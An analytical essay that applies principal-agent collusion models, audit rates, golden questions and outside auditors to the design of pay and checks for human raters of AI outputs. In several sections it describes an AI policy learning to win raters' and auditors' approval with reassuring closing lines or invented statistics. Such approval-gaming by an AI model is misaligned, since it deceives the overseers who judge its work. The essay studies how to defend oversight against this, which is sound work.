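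Açıkgöz worked out the wages in a similar model. Monitoring costs the supervisor $c_m$ and hard work costs the agent $c_e$. A check produces evidence of the agent's effort with probability $\mu$. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't fabricate it, and wages can't fall below zero. Suppose she earns nothing for an empty report and $s$ for evidence of hard work. Acting alone, she looks if

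$$s \ge \frac{c_m}{\mu}$$

But if she and the agent agree that she won't look, he has no reason to work either, and together they save both costs. In this contract, the agent earns as much after an empty report as after a good one, so only her bonus is at stake. To prevent the deal, it has to satisfy

$$s \ge \frac{c_m+c_e}{\mu}$$

The table shows the results if each cost is 1 and a check produces evidence half the time.

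| Deals that the contract prevents | Supervisor's pay for evidence of hard work | Principal's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding evidence after a check | 2 | 3 |
| Also the agent paying the supervisor not to look | 4 | 4 |
| Also the principal paying the supervisor not to look, to save on wages | 6 | 6 |

Preventing every deal doubles the cost here, from 3 to 6. Açıkgöz's formulas give a larger increase when monitoring costs more than the agent's effort and checks sometimes fail.

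The example also shows why, as he found, preventing one kind of collusion doesn't prevent the other. Under the contract in the first row, a deal not to look saves the pair 2 and costs them only 1 in expected bonuses. Conversely, a high wage for evidence of hard work wouldn't stop the supervisor from hiding evidence of shirking, so reporting that evidence needs a separate reward.

Other models are more favourable to the principal. Bac and Kucuksenel found conditions under which the principal can ignore one kind of collusion or the other. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) showed that collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs in a model where the supervisor reports hard information.

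Much of the extra cost in Açıkgöz's model shouldn't arise in rating work either. The bonus rises from 2 to 4 because the agent can share what he saves by not working. A policy has no savings to share, so the developer's bonus only has to outweigh what the rater saves by skipping checks. The developer also pays the policy no wages, which removes the temptation in the last row. But the contract still has to allow for the policy's outputs making a check seem less worthwhile to the rater.

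### Pay for documented findings

A bare approval contains no evidence that the rater checked anything. The developer could pay her extra for documented findings, such as the sentence from the drug label that gives the dose. Suppose a check costs her a dollar, including the time to copy the sentence, and gives her something to document 80% of the time. A bonus of just over $1.25 per finding would then make checking worthwhile, even without audits.

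This works best if the developer pays for evidence that an answer is right as well as evidence that it is wrong. If it pays only for errors, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rises with the rater's confidence in the answer. With a perfect check, the bonus would have to exceed 3.33 dollars if she believes 70% of answers are right, and 10 dollars if a reassuring closing line raises her belief to 90%. A bonus for either finding can stay at about 1.25 dollars, because her belief about the answer doesn't affect her chance of finding the sentence she needs as evidence. Asking for the same record with every verdict also avoids the bias in the worked model, where only rejections needed a write-up.

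Paying for errors also gives raters a reason to invent them. Açıkgöz's model assumes they don't, but a rater who earns 3.33 dollars per reported error could make one up in seconds. Training on her verdicts would steer the policy away from right answers. If the developer charged her 20 dollars for each invented error it found by auditing rejections, it would have to audit more than one rejection in six to make inventing errors unprofitable.

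Raters who are paid a bonus for confirming evidence can abuse it in a different way, by copying a sentence that mentions the drug in a claim but not the dose. This is easier to catch than a skipped check, because an auditor only has to compare one sentence with one claim.

### How many verdicts to audit

Under the worked model's checking condition, a rater who would otherwise approve an answer unchecked will check it if the audit rate satisfies

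$$a > \frac{c}{d(1-q)L}$$

With a checking cost of one dollar and a perfect check, the audit rate has to exceed these values:

| Penalty for a false approval, dollars | Believed accuracy 70% | Believed accuracy 90% | Believed accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 33% | 100% | Impossible |
| 20 | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 6% | 17% | 33% |

If a persuasive policy raises the rater's belief that an answer is correct from 70% to 90%, the developer has to audit three times as often, even though the answers are no better. At 100%, auditing everything only makes her indifferent between checking and skipping.

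Large penalties would let the developer audit less often, but they are hard to impose on people who earn 14 dollars an hour. A 60-dollar penalty would take more than four hours' pay. In practice, the developer would have to penalize raters by withholding a bonus or future work, so the penalty can't be larger than what those are worth to them.

Persuasion can also make audits too expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose a thorough audit costs 10 dollars and the penalty is 20. Of every 100 answers, 30 are wrong, and a rater who checks approves the other 70. If she believes 70% of the answers are right, the developer has to audit about 12 of these approvals to keep her checking, which costs 117 dollars. If she believes 90% are right, the developer has to audit 35 for 350 dollars, and at 95% it has to audit all 70 for 700. That is more than the 600 dollars the developer would lose on the 30 false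 approvals if she didn't check at all, at the worked model's 20 dollars each.

Telling raters the true error rate lets the developer audit 17% of approvals instead of 50%, because it brings raters' estimate of the AI's accuracy back to 70%. The developer must first know the error rate, which it can learn only from audits that find the errors.

The developer also has to audit rejections, because otherwise a rater could avoid every penalty by rejecting everything. If the penalty for rejecting a right answer is 20 dollars and the rater believes 70% of answers are right, the developer has to audit about 7% of rejections to make checking cheaper for the rater than rejecting everything unchecked.

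### Golden questions

Developers can also mix in golden questions, which are test items whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models a company that pays a rater a base wage, plus a bonus if she does well enough on $n$ of these questions. The rater knows this rule when she chooses how much care to take with all her work. In one version, her care is the share of items she judges properly, and she guesses on the rest. The company estimates her care by maximum likelihood, as the level that makes her answers to the golden questions most probable, and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark.

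A longer test makes it safer for a rater to take less care, so she cuts back until any further saving in effort would be worth less than the added risk of losing the bonus. As the company adds test items, she moves closer to the pass mark, and her chance of failing through bad luck shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items. If she kept her care at a fixed level above the pass mark, that chance would shrink exponentially.

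In the simplest case, each item gives a score that averages her level of care, $\theta$, with a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is $\tau$, the bonus is worth $W$ to her and an extra unit of care costs her $E'(\theta)$, she chooses the level at which

$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\,e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta)$$

The left-hand side is the increase in the rater's expected bonus from an extra unit of care. Suppose each unit takes her the same effort, and the bonus is worth exactly one unit's effort to her. With 100 test items, she aims 0.17 above the pass mark and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400, she aims only 0.10 above it and fails 2.1% of the time. If she had kept the 0.17 margin, she would have failed the longer test only 0.04% of the time.

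The company can still get the care it wants by adjusting the pass mark and the bonus. But even a rater who takes that much care will sometimes lose the bonus by bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. The result therefore depends on raters disliking risk. If they don't mind it, like the rater in the worked model, a single test item is enough in theory.

Paying in proportion to the average score reduces the risk faster than a pass-or-fail bonus does. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's care directly then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter, compared with about 44% under the pass-or-fail bonus. However, a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how careful the rater is.

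### Test items that raters recognise

The golden-questions model assumes that raters take the same care with test items as with everything else. Raters who can recognise the test items only have to be careful with those. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* therefore recommends questions whose answers are certain and that look like ordinary work.

The researchers tried this with 90 people recruited online, who judged which of two AI responses was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, including two golden questions, and earned £1, plus a £0.50 bonus for getting both golden questions right. Half of the people saw golden questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw golden questions that each included an instruction to choose a particular response.

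| Golden questions | Accuracy on other items, people who passed | Accuracy on other items, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions seem to separate careful raters from careless ones better. But each person judged only seven other items, and the difference between the two gaps, about four percentage points, could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

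The researchers' method of choosing golden questions suits preferences better than facts. They picked the pairs for which a reward model predicted people's preferences with the highest confidence, and suggested that experts could then filter the selection. If the better answer is obvious at a glance, the question tests whether raters are paying attention, and a rater could pass every such test without looking up a dose. The reward model might also have learned from hurried raters to favour a reassuring closing line. It could then give a wrong answer a high-confidence preference, and a rater who checked would fail the test.

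Planted errors avoid both problems, because the developer knows where each error is and can choose ones that only a real check would expose. They also limit how far a persuasive output can lower the value of a check. Suppose 6% of answers contain a planted error and approving one always costs the rater 20 dollars. A perfect check is then worth at least 1.20 dollars per answer, more than the dollar it costs, even if the closing line convinces her that every other answer is right. With audits alone, the developer would have to audit half of her approvals to make checking worthwhile if she believed 90% of the answers were right.

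Planting errors works only if raters know roughly how common the errors are and the answers containing them have the same closing lines and layout as the rest. The errors also have to vary. If the developer plants only wrong doses, raters will learn to check doses and may overlook a missing warning about kidney disease.

### Auditors who miss the same errors

The audit rates above assume that an audit always exposes a false approval. If auditors miss some errors, the developer has to audit more often. In the reading study with three-minute limits, raters caught only about 35% of wrong answers after the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model. If auditors did no better, the required audit rate at a 20-dollar penalty and a believed accuracy of 70% would rise from 17% to 48%.

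Even that figure assumes that auditors and raters miss different errors. If an invented statistic convinces both, even auditing every answer won't expose it. Audits can then do harm by penalizing a careful rater who rejects the answer, since the auditor thinks she is wrong. She would earn more by predicting what the auditor will believe. The developer would see raters and auditors agree more often and might mistake this for better work. Bonuses wouldn't solve the problem either, since the raters in the reading study earned twice as much for a right verdict as for a wrong one and still missed more errors after training.

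Experts may be harder to mislead, but they are expensive. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculated that, for three of four preference datasets, experts would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's judgments to tell whether she was careful, even under ideal conditions. For a rater who makes 1,000 judgments a week, this could mean inspecting several hundred every week. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating themselves, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

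The numbers are so high because people often disagree about which of two answers is better, which can make careful judgments look much like guesses. Where answers are clearly right or wrong, experts should need to inspect far fewer. The dataset with the clearest preferences needed much smaller samples than the other three.

The paper's cheaper alternative is to give raters some items twice and see whether they make the same choice both times. This catches raters who guess, but not raters who always choose the answer with the reassuring line, because their choices are consistent.

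### Rotation and outside auditors

Tirole thought that hidden favours usually depend on repeated dealings, so he expected organisations to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short. His examples include civil servants who move between posts and consultants who work only briefly with each firm. Anonymous review at academic journals has a similar advantage, because the author and the referee in effect deal with each other only once.

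A policy has no such relationship with a rater, so rotation has nothing to break up, and the replacement rater will see the policy's outputs too. Rotation might still help with fatigue, which is one possible reason testers in Anthropic's permission study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Short relationships also weaken the developer's threat to withhold future tasks, because a rater who expects to leave next week has little to lose. If this cuts the effective penalty from 60 dollars to 10, the audit rate needed at a believed accuracy of 70% rises from 6% to 33%. Tirole noted that consultants often have limited access to information. New raters have a similar disadvantage, because they don't yet know what mistakes the policy tends to make.

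His suggestion of independent auditors is more useful here. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. They showed that the best contract may use external auditors at random. Auditors of AI outputs need more than independence from the developer, because an outside auditor who reads the same answer under the same time limit may be misled by the same closing line. A pharmacist who looked up the dose before seeing the answer would be harder to mislead.

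Kofman and Lawarree also found that punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A policy offers no bribes, but harsher training penalties for the errors that raters catch could have a similar effect, because they give a greater advantage to outputs whose errors raters miss. The penalties also favour right answers, so the result depends on whether the policy learns more easily to be right or to hide its mistakes.

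Tirole warned that auditors need watching too, and asked, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" In AI training, the policy can learn to win the auditors' approval as well. Training on their verdicts corrects some of the raters' mistakes, but it also rewards any error the auditors miss. The developer could keep the verdicts of a few slow, thorough auditors out of training and use them only to measure accuracy. If raters' approvals kept rising while these auditors found no improvement, the developer would know that the policy was winning approval by some means other than being right more often.
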